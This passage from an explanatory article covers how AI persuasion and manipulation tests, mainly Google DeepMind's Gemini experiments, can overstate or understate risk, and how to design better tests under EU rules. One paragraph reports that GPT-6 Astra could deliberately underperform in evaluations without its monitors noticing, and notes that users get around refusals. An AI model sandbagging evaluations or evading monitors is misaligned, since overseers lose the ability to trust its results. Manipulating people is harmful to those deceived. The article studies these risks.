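Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, so a company that tested only one domain could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others. But the comparison materials also differed, and the health cards, which presented reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. That left the AI less room to do better. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

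India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries often gave similar results. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one region may not apply in another. However, their comparisons combined the experimental groups within each country, so they measure only how often people changed their views or acted. People in one country may simply be more willing to sign petitions. To show that AI manipulation works better in one country than in another, the researchers would need to compare its advantage over the cards in each.

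The researchers acknowledge that an online study is far from real life and that nobody suffered real harm. They did not test voice or video, highly personalised attempts to manipulate vulnerable people, or settings such as companionship and romance. They also left out cases where someone uses a model to write propaganda for others to spread. Because the experiments compared the model only with cards, they cannot show whether it manipulates people better than a salesperson would.

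### What a high score can show

To conclude from a high score that a model is dangerous, a developer needs evidence that people outside the test would listen to the model, that the effect would last long enough to matter, and that the resulting decisions would hurt someone.

The most obvious way these tests can overstate the danger is by forcing people to pay attention. Participants had to keep talking to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In the policy experiments, the researchers also kept them from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictional, which stopped them from checking what Gemini told them. Outside a test, few people may start talking at all. Chen and colleagues' ordinary Meta campaign, for example, got a 0.38% response.

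So few conversations will rarely decide an election, but a fraudster needs only a few victims. At the same response rate, a scam that reached a million people would start 3,800 conversations, and a model that raised the success rate in those conversations by one percentage point would produce 38 more victims. Exposure is also not a barrier when people already use the chatbot every day.

A model with a high score should also be more persuasive than what is available without it. OpenAI's framework explicitly requires a risk to be new compared with the tools of 2021. If an old campaign video persuades people as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot may still be harmful, but restricting it would do less to protect people.

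### What a low score can show

Companies more often want to show that a model is safe to release. A low persuasion score supports that claim only if the test was likely to elicit the most dangerous persuasion the model can produce.

OpenAI warned in its report on o3-mini that talking to a model repeatedly over weeks or months could affect people in ways that its tests missed. The experiments with Gemini have the same weakness, since they tested only one conversation and a fraudster can build up trust over a month.

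Weak prompting is another cause. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it clearly more persuasive, and so did selecting its replies with a second model trained on past shifts in opinion. A company that tried only one simple instruction would miss both gains. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

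Refusals can mislead in the same way. With its safety training in place, o1 refused to write the political messages. A low score for that version would reflect the safeguard rather than the model's ability, and users often find ways around safeguards. Newer models might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This does not show that it would do so unprompted in a persuasion test, but testers can no longer assume that a low score reflects a model's best effort.

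Even a perfectly run test can miss a large effect if it has too few people. Suppose a test has 1,100 people in each group, half of the control group supports a policy, and the model appears to have no effect. The 95% confidence interval would still run from about −4 to +4 percentage points. If ten million people later had a similar conversation, a four-point effect would change 400,000 minds. To narrow the interval to half a point either side, the test would need about 77,000 people per group.

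A company that claims a model is dangerous should therefore check that even the lower end of the interval is a worrying effect. If it claims the model is safe, it should check that the upper end is tolerable at the scale on which people will use the model. A percentile of raters' scores cannot support either claim, because it has no known relation to the number of people who would change their minds or behaviour.

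### Designing a more informative test

Measuring behaviour would bring a test closer to the harm, and the experiments with Gemini show that this is feasible, though the choices could be more revealing. An investment that lost money on average would let researchers distinguish bad decisions from well-informed ones, and they could refund everyone afterwards. If all participants saw the same petition, researchers could tell whether a conversation both changed people's opinions and made them more willing to act.

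AI persuasion is best compared with real materials. Chen and colleagues used advertisements that campaigns had run, so their results show what a campaign would gain by switching to a chatbot. The cards in Google DeepMind's study imitated search results, analysts' opinions and customer reviews, and the cards' strength varied between domains. A test of financial manipulation could compare the model with a real sales brochure or a known scam message. It should also include a group that sees no persuasion, because if the AI and the brochure were equally harmful, comparing only those two would not reveal the harm.

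A follow-up shows whether the effect lasts. Chen and colleagues contacted their first group of participants again after five weeks, and 3,412 of 5,198 responded. Following up is harder when the test uses falsehoods. Google DeepMind's researchers corrected participants immediately with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. This was the responsible choice, but it meant they could not measure how long false beliefs would have lasted. Developers could study duration with honest arguments about ordinary policies, though the effects of lies may fade at a different rate.

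To estimate exposure, a developer could copy Chen and colleagues' small advertising campaigns, the first of which cost about $200. It could also use its own records. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write the final reply, and counted how often its replies broke various rules. The same method could measure how often a model pushes users towards a political view or a purchase they had not asked about, but not whether the users changed their minds.

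None of this shows that a higher test score means more influence in the field. Developers could find out with harmless field trials. For instance, a clinic could send patients vaccination reminders written by several models under different instructions, and researchers could run the same texts through the laboratory test. If the models and instructions with larger test effects also led more patients to get vaccinated, the test would have some trial-level surrogacy. Similarly, OpenAI's framework already uses slower, more thorough studies to check its automated tests.

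Such a programme would have to be large. With ten combinations of model and instructions, an observed correlation of 0.6 between test and field results would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test might be useless. With 40 combinations, the interval would be about 0.35 to 0.77. Each field trial would also need thousands of patients, because reminders usually raise uptake by only about one percentage point. Once a developer relied on the test, it would have to keep checking the test against live results, as companies do with the AI judges that evaluate their products.

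A test that predicts which messages will get people vaccinated may still fail to predict which will defraud them. A vaccination reminder helps people do what they may already intend to do, while a scam has to get them to act against their interests, often despite their suspicion. Harmless trials would be most convincing if they also included difficult requests, such as asking people to give time or money to a legitimate charity.

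### Ethical limits and the European code

No responsible trial can measure the worst outcomes directly. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers cannot defend causing real harm to participants, so they used small, apparent losses as a sign of larger risks. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw their work. Even a harmless field trial needs similar oversight, along with either consent or a setting where people already expect the message, such as a clinic that sends approved reminders. The Zurich researchers had the same obligation even though they used a public forum.

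European law makes the gap between test results and actual harm more important. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies with the most capable models to assess four major risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. Despite its decision in 2025, OpenAI has a policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that lists the same four risks.

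According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A company therefore has to judge before release whether significant harm is likely, using experiments that can't ethically cause more than minimal harm. The researchers argue for also testing how a model tries to influence people, because a manipulative attempt disrespects a person's ability to reason even if it fails. A developer can measure such attempts safely and has reason to correct a model that makes them. Their results show, though, that a model that makes fewer such attempts may be just as good at changing people's minds.
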